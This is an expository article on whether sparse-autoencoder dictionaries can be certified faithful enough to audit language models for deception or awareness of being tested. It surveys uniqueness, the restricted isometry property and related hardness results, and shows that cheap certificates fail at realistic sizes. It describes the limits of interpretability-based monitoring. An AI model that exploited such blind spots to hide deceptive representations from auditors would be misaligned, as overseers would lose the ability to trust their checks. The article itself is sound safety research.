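# Can anyone verify that an interpretability dictionary is faithful enough to audit a model?

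## Sparse dictionaries of activations and the claims an auditor needs

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a neural network computes internally, and one of its standard tools is the sparse dictionary. To build one, researchers record a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, then learn a long list of directions such that each recording is roughly a sum of a few of them. Many of these directions track something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of a dog. Auditors would like to use the list to find out whether a model represents that it is being tested or is about to mislead a user, but this only works if the list is faithful to the model. "Faithful" covers several different claims. The mathematics that would settle one of them comes from signal processing, where researchers worked out decades ago when a sum of a few known signals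 can be decomposed in only one way.

### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of M numbers, called an activation. In Pythia-160M, a small open model often used in research, M is 768. Examining what makes each of the 768 numbers large usually explains little, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

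The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic model, in which each feature has a direction and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of M dimensions has room for only M mutually perpendicular directions. With more features, some directions must overlap, so a reading of one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference is limited as long as few features are present at once.

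The smallest case has two features in one dimension. One feature is stored as +1 and the other as −1, so the activation is the difference between them. A positive number is read as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This reading is correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the activation is 0. If each is independently present on 1% of tokens, both are present on one token in 10,000. Three features fit into a plane in much the same way, at 120 degrees to each other. Each can be read correctly when it is present alone, but when all three are equally strong they sum to zero, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish that activation from one with no features.

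Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that neurons can respond to several things even in networks with spare dimensions, and that dictionary methods can produce interpretable features even where there is no superposition. A dictionary of interpretable features is therefore weak evidence that the network stores information in superposition.

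### How a sparse autoencoder builds the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that learns the dictionary from recorded activations. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Their sizes will serve as a running example: M = 768 dimensions, N = 4,096 features, and at most k = 40 features active per token. Their standard SAE works in four steps.

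1. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b from the activation x and multiplies the result by a learned matrix W. This gives 4,096 scores, one per feature.
2. The sparsifier, here a function named TopK, keeps the 40 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The resulting list z is the code, and the set of features with nonzero weights is its support.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b. The matrix D is the dictionary. It has 768 rows and 4,096 columns, and each column is one feature, scaled to length 1.
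4. Training adjusts W, D and b to shrink the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. Nelson and colleagues ran this over 512 million tokens.

An older design sets negative scores to zero and, instead of a hard limit k, adds a penalty on the sum of the weights to the loss. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this design as the standard form. The unit length of the columns is important here because, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every weight tiny and every column long, with no gain in sparsity.

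It matters for auditing that the loss does not measure what a feature means. Labels come afterwards, typically from a language model that reads passages on which a feature is active and proposes a description. It also matters that the encoder produces the code an auditor sees in a single quick pass. Classical sparse coding instead searches, for each activation, for the best code with at most k nonzero weights. That search is intractable in general, which is one reason to use an encoder, but training does not force the encoder's code to be the best one, let alone the only one.

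An outsider with modest hardware can work on a dictionary the size of the one in the running example, which contains about 3.1 million numbers, fewer than a phone photograph. Karvonen and colleagues also trained more than 200 SAEs for open release, including some with about 4,000 features on the same Pythia model.

### When an activation has only one code

Suppose a toy dictionary with M = 2 has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, with the labels "French", "legal text" and "this is a test". One code for the activation (1, 1) gives weight 1 to "French" and weight 1 to "legal text". Another gives weight √2 to "this is a test" and 0 to the other two. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, so two auditors using the same dictionary could reach different conclusions without either making an arithmetic mistake. One could report that the model is processing a French legal text,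 and the other that the model represents being under test.

This depends on the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of features that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with nonzero weights, equals zero. In the toy dictionary, no two features lie on the same line, so any two are independent. All three together are dependent, because (1, 0) + (0, 1) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = 0, which makes the spark 3.

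The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) shows that every activation has at most one code with k or fewer active features if and only if the spark is greater than 2k. If two different codes z and z′ of this kind rebuild the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, so the features in z − z′ are dependent. There are at most 2k of them, so the spark cannot exceed 2k. Conversely, if some set of 2k or fewer features is dependent, splitting it into two halves and moving one half to the other side of the equation gives two codes for one activation. The toy dictionary has a spark of 3, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for codes with a single active feature, and the code for the French contract has two.

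For the running example, the spark has to be at least 81. The largest possible value is 769, and Lu notes that a matrix with randomly drawn entries reaches it with probability one. A trained dictionary isn't drawn at random, but exact cancellation among its learned decimal numbers still seems unlikely, so the uniqueness question might not be very worrying if activations came without error.

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. If the third toy feature instead points one degree away from (1, 0), the spark is still 3 and codes with one active feature are still unique. But an activation of length 1 halfway between those two features is less than 1% away from a multiple of either, so an auditor who tolerates a 1% error again has two codes for it, with no feature in common.

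The simplest warning sign of this is coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different features. It is 0 when all features are perpendicular and 1 when two of them lie on the same line. In the original toy dictionary it is about 0.71, and with the one-degree neighbour it is 0.9998. But coherence is computed only from pairs, and sets of 10 or 50 features can also nearly cancel even when no two of them are alike.

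The restricted isometry property, or RIP, covers those sets too. A dictionary has the RIP of order s with constant δ, for some δ below 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s active features. In words, the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code. The order that matters is 2k, again because the difference between two codes has up to 2k active features. If δ is below 1 at order 2k, the difference cannot vanish and codes are unique. The RIP also limits how far apart two imperfect codes can be. Suppose that z and z′ both rebuild x to within a distance ε. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, and the left-hand inequality gives

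‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ).

A feature that is active in one code and absent from the other must therefore have a weight below that bound, so two auditors can disagree only about weak features. With δ = 0.5, the bound is about 2.8ε. With the one-degree neighbour, 1 − δ is about 0.00015 and the bound is more than 160ε, which is too large to rule out disagreement about strong features.

The size of ε in practice matters just as much. Nelson and colleagues scale activations to length 1 and report an average squared error of 0.166 for their standard SAE on Pythia-160M, so a typical reconstruction error has length about 0.4. With ε at that value, the bound allows two acceptable codes to differ by as much as 0.8, even if δ = 0, which no dictionary with more features than dimensions can reach. This is a worst case, and real codes may well agree more closely, but verifying the RIP would not by itself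 settle what an auditor can conclude from an SAE of this quality.

The classical results also allow negative weights, while TopK in practice gives positive ones. Nelson and colleagues note that trained dictionaries often contain both a feature and a near-copy of its opposite, apparently because the weights cannot change sign. An exactly opposite pair has coherence 1 and spark 2, so even codes with one active feature fail the classical test for uniqueness, although positive weights would distinguish the two features. A dictionary can therefore fail the test for a harmless reason. Requiring positive weights does not remove the ambiguity in the French contract example, where both codes were already positive.

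### Four claims inside "faithful"

All of this concerns only whether a given dictionary allows one code per activation. Auditors need more than that, and researchers who call a dictionary faithful may be making any of four claims.

- Uniqueness: given the dictionary, each activation has only one sufficiently sparse code, up to small errors.
- Reproducibility: a second training run on the same model yields the same features.
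- Completeness: the dictionary leaves out little that matters to the model's behaviour.
- Use: the model's later computation depends on the feature in the way its label suggests.

Surveys of the field make similar distinctions but divide the claims differently. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels and distinguish between recovering a feature's value, identifying its direction and showing that the network relies on it. Barez and colleagues score stability, completeness and causal validity separately. These distinctions are necessary because any of the four claims can hold while another fails.

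Two training runs can learn different dictionaries even when each dictionary gives every activation a unique code. For example, if both features can be active at once, the perpendicular features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give every point in the plane exactly one code. So do (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are the first pair turned by 45 degrees. Both dictionaries reconstruct all data perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction loss, and two runs can end with different features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the corresponding theoretical distinction between recovering the code when the dictionary is known and recovering the dictionary itself. Training can also get stuck. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case with two true features and two learned ones, in which one learned feature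 responds to both true features and the other never activates. A lower loss is possible, but small adjustments cannot reach it, so gradient descent stays there.

Reproducibility doesn't make codes unique either. If every training run returned the same three toy features, the dictionary would be perfectly stable, but the activation (1, 1) would still have two codes. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some share of the data.

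A dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still be incomplete. Suppose activations look like (10, 0.1) and the dictionary contains only (1, 0). Codes are unique, every run finds the same feature, and the reconstruction captures 99.99% of the squared length. But if the next layer uses only the second coordinate, the dictionary misses everything that determines the output. A dictionary can also capture everything without explaining anything. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. It could store a separate feature for every activation and reconstruct them all perfectly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which evaluates SAEs on models including Pythia-160M, concludes that good functional behaviour in real SAEs does not guarantee reproducible features either.

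The claim that a model uses a feature is the one furthest from the geometry of its activations. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and its next layer reads only the first coordinate. The dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) could be unique, reproducible and complete, and the feature (0, 1) could be labeled "deception" and be active on exactly the deceptive passages, yet deleting it from the activation would not change what the model does. Conversely, a feature that appears in only one training run can still steer the model when a researcher adds it to the activation, because adding almost any direction that the next layer reads will have some effect.

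Labels can also fail through what researchers call feature absorption, in which a feature is silent on some of the tokens its label describes. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that is active on 95% of tokens beginning with S and silent on an arbitrary 5%. Barez and colleagues describe how a feature specific to the token "short" takes over part of the "starts with S" direction. One active feature then represents what would otherwise take two, which the sparsity limit rewards. A person who checks the "starts with S" feature only by reading passages where it is active will miss these exceptions, because the label is correct in all of those passages.

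The claims an auditor needs depend on the conclusion. To show that a particular feature makes a model refuse requests, the auditor only needs to establish that the model uses that feature. To conclude that no feature related to concealment was active in a month of transcripts, the auditor needs all four claims. Without them, another equally good code might have contained such a feature, another training run might have found one that this dictionary lacks, the unexplained part of the activation might represent concealment, or the labelled feature might fail to activate in the cases that matter. This negative conclusion is harder to support, but it is also more useful in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

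### Certificates and spot checks

A flaw in a dictionary is often easy to confirm once somebody has found it. In the running example, a set of 80 or fewer linearly dependent features disproves uniqueness, and anybody can check the dependence with a routine calculation in a fraction of a second. Showing that no such set exists is much harder. There are more than 10¹⁶⁹ ways to choose 80 features out of 4,096, and finding the spark or the RIP constant of an arbitrary dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method avoids an enormous search in the worst case.

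One way to avoid the search is to use a certificate, which is the output of a check that never passes a dictionary lacking the property but may reject one that has it. Such a check can be based on coherence, the size of the largest overlap between any two features. A computer can compare all 8.4 million pairs of features in the running example almost instantly, and if every overlap is small enough, no set of 80 can cancel. Because the check uses only the largest overlap, it must allow for overlaps adding up in the worst possible way, so it rejects many dictionaries in which they do not. After a rejection, the auditor still doesn't know whether the dictionary has the property.

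The alternative is a spot check, which tests a sample of cases to estimate how often errors occur. Suppose an auditor draws 200 of the 4,096 features at random, checks each label carefully and finds no errors. The standard calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of the labels are wrong, so about 60 could still be wrong. If one of those belongs to the feature for concealment, the audit has failed where it mattered most. A larger sample helps with labels, since there are only 4,096 of them, but not much with combinations of features. If the auditor tested a million random sets of 80 features and found no failures, the same calculation would put the failure rate below about three in a million, which would still allow more than 10¹⁶³ of the 10¹⁶⁹ possible sets to fail.

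A sample also gives evidence only about the source it came from. Codes may be drawn from ordinary web text, but an auditor is often worried about inputs that are rare there or that someone chose deliberately. When a spot check finds a failure, however, the auditor has a specific bad case to show, which a failed certificate never provides.

Spark, coherence and the RIP are properties of the matrix D alone, so anyone who holds the dictionary can look for a certificate of uniqueness without seeing the model or its training data. The other three claims require more access. An auditor needs at least one more training run to test reproducibility, and the model itself to test completeness and use.

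## The proofs that checking every combination of features is intractable

A check can be easy even when there are too many combinations to list. A phone, for example, finds the shortest route across a city almost instantly without listing every possible route. Similarly, a clever method might determine whether any 80 of 4,096 features nearly cancel without trying every combination. The evidence against such a method comes partly from proofs about the hardest possible dictionaries and partly from conjectures about random ones. All of this evidence concerns uniqueness, the only claim an auditor could check from the dictionary alone, given enough computing time.

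Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers look for a reduction, an efficient procedure that turns every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer.

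### From cliques to the spark

The older problem in this case is to decide whether a given network contains a clique of size q, meaning q points that are all directly linked to one another. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, turn this into a question about the spark of a matrix, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent.

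Tillmann and Pfetsch build a matrix with one column for each link and one row for each point. Each column has a 1 in the rows of the two points its link joins and a 0 in every other row. Suppose q is 5. A clique of five points has 10 links, but the 10 columns for those links have nonzero entries in only 5 rows. Tillmann and Pfetsch then add 4 rows filled with powers of very large numbers. The 10 columns now have nonzero entries in only 9 rows, and 10 vectors in 9 dimensions are always linearly dependent.

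The added rows also prevent accidental dependence. Ten links that do not form a clique touch at least six points, so their columns have nonzero entries in at least 10 rows. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that the large numbers then keep these columns independent, and that every set of fewer than 10 columns is also independent. The spark of this matrix is therefore at most 10 exactly when the network contains a clique of five. The same construction works for any larger q, so a fast method for computing the spark would also find cliques quickly.

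Researchers had described computing the spark as NP-hard for years before this, apparently without a proof or a reference. Tillmann and Pfetsch found that an earlier proof by Leonid Khachiyan covered one case, deciding whether the spark exceeds the number of rows, which is 768 in the running example. An auditor needs to know whether the spark exceeds 80, so the more general result is the relevant one.

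### From the spark to the RIP

The spark only concerns exact cancellation. For near-cancellation, the relevant property is the RIP, which requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) shows that a fast RIP test would answer every spark question. The proof assumes an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that instantly and correctly decides whether a matrix has the RIP at a given order and constant δ. The task is to determine whether any K or fewer columns of an M × N integer matrix Ψ are linearly dependent.

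1. Let P be the largest absolute value in Ψ. Divide every entry by C, the smallest power of two that is at least √(MN) · P, and call the result Φ. Dividing by a constant does not change which columns are dependent. It does ensure that Φ never lengthens a vector, so the upper inequality of the RIP holds automatically and only the lower one is in question.
2. If K or fewer columns are dependent, some code z with at most K nonzero weights gives Φz = 0. The RIP of order K then fails for every δ below 1.
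3. If no K columns are dependent, take any K columns of Ψ and form the table of their inner products. The determinant of this table is positive because the columns are independent. It is also an integer, because all the entries are integers, so it is at least 1. The determinant is the product of the table's K eigenvalues, and none of these exceeds KMP². The smallest eigenvalue must therefore be at least 1/(KMP²)^(K−1), since otherwise the product would fall below 1.
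4. After the scaling, ‖Φz‖² is at least ‖z‖² divided by C²(KMP²)^(K−1), for every code z with at most K nonzero weights. Set δ to 1 minus the reciprocal of that number. The matrix Φ now has the RIP of order K with this δ exactly when the spark of Ψ is greater than K, so a single call to the oracle answers the question.

The proof depends on step 3, where the determinant cannot lie strictly between 0 and 1, so an integer matrix with no exact cancellation at order K can't come arbitrarily close to having one. The minimum distance from cancellation is tiny, but writing it down takes only a moderate number of digits, so the conversion is efficient.

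The toy dictionary from the previous section illustrates the procedure, with its third feature rescaled to (1, 1) so that all entries are integers. It has M = 2, N = 3 and P = 1, and C is 4 because √6 is about 2.4. For K = 2, the margin is 1/(16 · 4), so δ is 63/64, and the oracle confirms the RIP. For K = 3, δ is 575/576, and the oracle rejects the matrix because the first two columns sum to the third. The spark is therefore 3.

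For larger matrices, the δ in this proof is too close to 1 to matter in practice. Suppose the running example's dictionary had integer entries of at most 32,768. At order 80, 1 − δ would be about 10⁻¹¹⁰⁷, and the bound on how far two codes for the same activation can differ would be more than 10⁵⁵³ times the reconstruction error. That guarantee is too weak for an audit, and the proof doesn't rule out an efficient test of the RIP at a useful δ, such as 0.5.

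### Approximate answers are hard too

An auditor could also accept a test with a wide margin, which must pass good dictionaries and reject terrible ones but may do either with those in between. Weed (2018), in *Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, shows that the problem remains NP-hard for at least some margins. For every δ between 0 and 1, there are constants λ₁ and λ₂, both greater than 1, that make it NP-hard to distinguish matrices that have the RIP at order k with constant δ from matrices that lack it even at the lower order k/λ₁ and with the looser constant λ₂δ.

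The reduction starts from a logic puzzle. Each clause lists up to three variables, and an assignment satisfies the clause if it makes exactly one of them true. Some puzzles have an assignment that satisfies every clause. In others, every assignment fails on at least a fixed share of the clauses. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, even when every puzzle is guaranteed to be one or the other. Weed encodes a puzzle with n variables in a matrix with 3n columns, so that the sparse codes the matrix shrinks most correspond to good assignments. If the puzzle has a solution, some code with 2n nonzero weights keeps only half of its squared length. If it has none, every code with up to slightly more than 2n nonzero weights keeps more than half, by a fixed margin. A test precise enough to detect that margin could therefore tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. The proof concerns only the lower inequality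 of the RIP, which is the one that uniqueness depends on.

Weed's theorem does not give values for λ₁ and λ₂, which might be barely above 1. The codes in the main construction use two thirds of all columns, whereas a set of 80 in the running example uses only 2%. However, Weed extends the theorem to matrices with more columns than rows.

Proving hardness for a wider gap between good and bad matrices requires stronger assumptions. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (Natarajan and Wu, 2014) shows, assuming the Small-Set Expansion hypothesis, that it is hard to distinguish matrices that have the RIP at order k with a tiny δ from matrices that lack it even at order k/C with constant 1 − δ, where C can be arbitrarily large. An efficient test might therefore be unable to tell a matrix with δ = 0.01 from one that fails at δ = 0.99 and a tenth of the order. The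 hypothesis is a conjecture that it is NP-hard to tell networks containing a small group of points with nearly all its links inside the group from networks in which every small group sends nearly all its links outside.

In *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation*, Tang, Han and Zhang (2026) studied the k-sparse spectral norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector with k nonzero entries. A dictionary's smallest valid RIP constant, δ, is this norm applied to DᵀD − I, the table of overlaps between features with its diagonal set to zero. Simple methods estimate the norm to within a factor of √k. Assuming a conjecture about hidden cliques, Tang, Han and Zhang show that no efficient method can improve on this for all matrices by more than a logarithmic factor. At order k = 80, √k is about 9. An estimate that may be nine times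 too high is guaranteed to confirm that δ is below 1 only if δ is actually below about 0.11.

### Random dictionaries

All these proofs build special matrices, and a trained dictionary may be very different from them. Theorists have therefore also studied typical matrices, which have random entries. Such a matrix very probably has the RIP at order s when M is larger than roughly s log N/δ². Theorists did not know whether a computer could confirm this for a particular random matrix.

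In *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016) define a "certifier" as a test that accepts only matrices with the RIP and rejects at most a third of random matrices. A test based on coherence qualifies as long as the order stays below about √M, ignoring logarithmic factors. For M = 768, √M is about 28, but the running example needs an order of 80. Wang and colleagues argue that no efficient certifier works for much higher orders than the coherence test does.

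Wang and colleagues base their argument on the difficulty of finding hidden structure in random networks. In a random network of m points, a coin flip decides whether each pair is linked. Someone can then plant a clique by picking a group of points and adding all the missing links inside it. The planted clique hypothesis holds that no efficient algorithm can tell whether a network contains a planted clique when the clique's size is well below √m. Wang and colleagues make a weaker assumption, in which the hidden group only needs noticeably more links than chance would give it. Their result would therefore still hold if someone found an efficient algorithm that relies on a property specific to cliques.

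The proof connects this to dictionaries by converting the network into a matrix. Each entry is drawn from the upper half of a bell curve, or another suitable distribution, if two points are linked, and from the lower half if they aren't. A coin-flip network produces an ordinary random matrix, which a certifier usually passes. A network with a dense group produces a matrix that stretches some sparse code too much, which a certifier has to reject, so running the certifier would reveal the hidden group.

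Two features of this proof limit how far it applies to auditing. First, δ shrinks toward zero in the hard cases as the matrices grow, so they leave open whether a fixed δ such as 0.5 is easier to certify. Second, the planted flaw violates the upper inequality of the RIP, whereas an activation can have two codes only if the matrix violates the lower one.

In *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (2020), Ding, Kunisky and colleagues compare ordinary random matrices with matrices whose rows are almost perpendicular to a hidden sparse code, so multiplying the matrix by the code gives nearly zero. A certifier for any fixed δ between 0 and 1 must reject nearly all the matrices with a hidden code and pass ordinary ones, so it could tell the two kinds apart. Ding and colleagues prove that no polynomial in the matrix's entries can do this if its degree,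 the largest number of entries multiplied together in any one term, is well below s²/M.

Polynomials are only one kind of algorithm, but for many problems of this type, polynomials of degree D do about as well as the best known algorithms with a running time near N^D. The low-degree conjecture is that no algorithm with that running time does substantially better on such problems. If it is true, certifying the RIP of a random matrix takes about N^(s²/M) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The running time is then moderate when s is near √M and rises steeply beyond it.

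An algorithm by Pascal Koiran and Anastasios Zouzias needs only this much computation, so the estimate could not be much higher. It finds the worst distortion among all sets of r features, where r is smaller than s and close to s²/M. It then multiplies that distortion by (s − 1)/(r − 1) and passes the matrix if the result is at most δ. With r = 2, this is the coherence test.

### What the estimates give for 4,096 features

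Going through every set of 80 features in the running example would take about 10¹⁷⁰ checks. The exponent in the formula of Ding and colleagues is 80²/768, or about 8.3, and 4,096 to that power is roughly 10³⁰. That number is far smaller but still too large for an auditor, because a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need around 30,000 years.

The figure of 10³⁰ illustrates an asymptotic law and does not predict actual running time. The law describes how running time grows as matrices become very large, and it omits logarithmic factors in the exponent that could change the result by many orders of magnitude. A dictionary with 768 dimensions is also small by the standards of this theory. Ding and colleagues quote a standard bound on the probability that a random matrix lacks the RIP. With 4,096 columns and order 80, this bound drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only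 at about 146,000 dimensions.

Even with unlimited time, the algorithm of Koiran and Zouzias would probably not pass a dictionary of this size, and its "no" would be uninformative. With r = 9, it would examine about 10²⁷ sets of nine features. The dictionary could pass with a δ below 1 only if every set had a distortion of at most 8/79, or about 0.10. But among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair typically has an overlap of about 0.2, and any set of nine that includes this pair is at least that distorted.

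### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

The NP-hardness results depend only on P ≠ NP. The estimate for random matrices also depends on the low-degree conjecture, and work over the past two years has cast doubt on that conjecture.

Samuel Hopkins stated a precise form of the conjecture in his 2018 doctoral thesis. It covers problems with enough symmetry and some random noise. It requires noise because exceptions were already known without it, such as linear equations, which can be solved by elimination. Ding and colleagues rely on an informal version for "natural" problems and acknowledge that Hopkins's version does not quite apply to their matrices.

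Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the general form of the low-degree conjecture, which ties the degree of a polynomial to running time. They built random networks on n points that polynomials of degree nearly n cannot distinguish from networks whose links are set by coin flips. An algorithm can do so in about n^(log n) steps, even after noise has scrambled a fixed share of the links. For a variant of their example that uses rectangular tables, the shape of a dictionary, an algorithm can do so in polynomial time. The narrower form of the conjecture, about polynomial-time algorithms for symmetric networks, remained open until Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted it with a test that takes time proportional to the size of the network. Mao's construction also extends to entries drawn from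 a bell curve.

These counterexamples hide algebraic structure in the data, using error-correcting codes that an algorithm can detect but low-degree polynomials cannot. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adds another noisy problem for which the low-degree method wrongly suggests exponential running time, though this problem lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required. The counterexamples may not bear on a random matrix, since nobody hides error-correcting codes in one. Mao suggests repairing the conjecture by excluding structure of this kind, but how to state the exclusion is an open problem. Wein, one of the researchers behind the RIP estimate, uses the name "low-degree conjecture" loosely in the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), for a belief about a certain class of problems.

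A counterexample from March 2026 is harder to set aside. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) study a problem that statisticians already cared about, in which a small share of the data points lie on a line or in some other low-dimensional space. The low-degree method suggests that detecting this is hard, but a simple algorithm succeeds by looking for a few points that are close to linearly dependent. That sounds uncomfortably similar to looking for dependent features. The similarity is limited because, in their problem, two points on the same line are enough to reveal the structure. The hidden code of Ding and colleagues has about s/2 nonzero weights, so at order 80 some 40 columns have to combine before anything nearly cancels, and looking at a few columns at a time would not reveal it.

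None of these results provides a faster way to certify the RIP, and the theorem about polynomials holds even if the conjecture is false. But the step from "no low-degree polynomial works" to "no algorithm works" is weaker than it was in 2020, and N^(s²/M) now looks more like the running time of known methods than a limit on all algorithms. The planted clique hypothesis seems more secure, and Tang, Han and Zhang still rely on it in 2026. For their results on tensors, which are tables with three or more dimensions, they assume the low-degree conjecture only for the specific models they study, partly because of these counterexamples.

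### What hardness does not show

An auditor has one dictionary, a fixed set of 3.1 million numbers. Hardness results are about whole families of matrices, so they cannot show that this one dictionary is difficult to check. Trained dictionaries are neither random nor built to defeat a test. Their structure might make a proof of the RIP easier to find, or it might produce flaws that a minute's search would reveal. Bandeira and colleagues point out that their theorem allows for matrices whose RIP is easy to verify. Mathematicians can also design matrices and prove that they have the property. Kümmerle and Mixon (2026) do so in *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))* for a family of matrices at orders approaching M^(2/3), well beyond √M.

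The results do imply that a low spark is easier to demonstrate than a high one. A critic can prove that the spark is at most 80 by listing the dependent features, however they were found. A developer who wants to prove that the spark is greater than 80 has no comparable evidence to offer. Tillmann and Pfetsch show that deciding whether a matrix has the largest possible spark is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. If the "yes" answers always had short proofs too, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists also doubt.

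Tillmann and Pfetsch left open whether every violation of the RIP at a given δ has a short proof in the strict sense. In practice, a critic can again name the features, and the auditor can compute the eigenvalues of their 80-by-80 table of overlaps. Exact arithmetic can also efficiently decide whether any eigenvalue lies outside the allowed range, which appears to settle the formal question. Such a violation would refute the general guarantee, but the features involved might never be active together on real text.

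The spark is a poor target for an audit because almost every dictionary of real numbers passes. A given set of 768 columns is dependent only if the determinant of the square matrix they form is exactly zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the entries, and the matrices where it is zero take up no volume in the space of all matrices, just as a curve takes up no area on a sheet of paper. There are finitely many ways to choose 768 columns from 4,096, so the matrices for which any of these choices is dependent still take up no volume in total. A randomly drawn matrix therefore has the largest possible spark with probability one. The hardness proof for the spark uses deliberately constructed exceptions, whose integer entries cancel exactly.

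Near-dependence is much more common. In a random dictionary with 768 dimensions, even a typical set of 80 features has some code that keeps only about 46% of its squared length, and the worst of the 10¹⁷⁰ sets will be well below that. Apart from rounding, a developer could guarantee the largest possible spark, 769, without running any check, by adding random noise in the ninth decimal place to every entry. But two features one degree apart would still be one degree apart, and just as easy to confuse.

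## Cheap certificates applied to a dictionary of 4,096 features

An auditor has only one dictionary to check, so a certificate could be enough even if it is inconclusive for many others. Signal-processing researchers have developed several certificates for the uniqueness claim, and anyone who can download an SAE can run them. The running example has M = 768 dimensions, N = 4,096 features and k = 40 active features per token, and we can calculate much of the outcome from these three numbers without examining a trained dictionary.

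### From pairs of features to sets of 80

The coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different features. The inner products of any s features form an s × s matrix G. Its diagonal entries are 1 because features have unit length, and its other entries lie between −μ and μ. For a code z that uses only these features, ‖Dz‖² equals zᵀGz, so the RIP constant for this set is the greatest distance between 1 and an eigenvalue of G.

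Gershgorin's theorem limits that distance. Let v be an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and let vᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Row i of the equation Gv = λv gives

(λ − 1)vᵢ = Σ Gᵢⱼvⱼ, summed over the other s − 1 features j.

Each term on the right is at most μ|vᵢ|, so |λ − 1| is at most (s − 1)μ. This bound holds for every set of s features, so if (s − 1)μ is below 1, the dictionary has the RIP of order s with δ = (s − 1)μ.

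Codes with k active features are unique if δ is below 1 at order 2k. The certificate therefore passes when (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is equivalent to

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the toy dictionary from the first section, μ is about 0.71 and the right-hand side is about 1.2, so the certificate passes for at most one active feature. This is also the true limit, because the spark is 3. For larger dictionaries, the number of active features the certificate allows is usually well below the true limit.

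For k = 40, μ has to be below 1/79, or about 0.0127.

### No dictionary of this size can pass

With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the minimum. As stated by Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, the squared overlap averaged over all N² ordered pairs, including each feature with itself, is at least 1/M. To see why, consider the full N × N table of overlaps. Its eigenvalues sum to N, and at most M of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least N²/M. That sum equals the sum of all squared entries in the table. Removing the N ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining pairs gives

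μ² ≥ (N − M) / (M(N − 1)).

For the running example, μ is at least 0.0325 for any choice of features. The formula for k then gives at most 15.9, so the coherence certificate cannot certify any dictionary of this size beyond k = 15. An auditor who wants a useful margin, such as δ = 0.5, can certify at most k = 8. Certifying k = 40 would require a dictionary with at most 875 features, only 107 more than it has dimensions.

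A sharper version of Gershgorin's argument adds up each feature's own largest overlaps instead of assuming they all equal μ. It takes little more computation, but the same average still stops it at k = 17 or earlier. Random directions do much worse than the Welch minimum because their closest pair overlaps by about 0.2, which ends the certificate at two or three active features.

An auditor who runs this check at k = 40 learns nothing about the dictionary from a rejection, because the check rejects every dictionary of that shape.

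### Overlaps in trained dictionaries

SAE training alone does not minimize overlaps. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf fine-tuned four versions of a 65,536-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One used the ordinary reconstruction loss, and the other three added increasingly strong penalties on squared overlaps. The total squared overlap was highest without the penalty and fell as the penalty grew.

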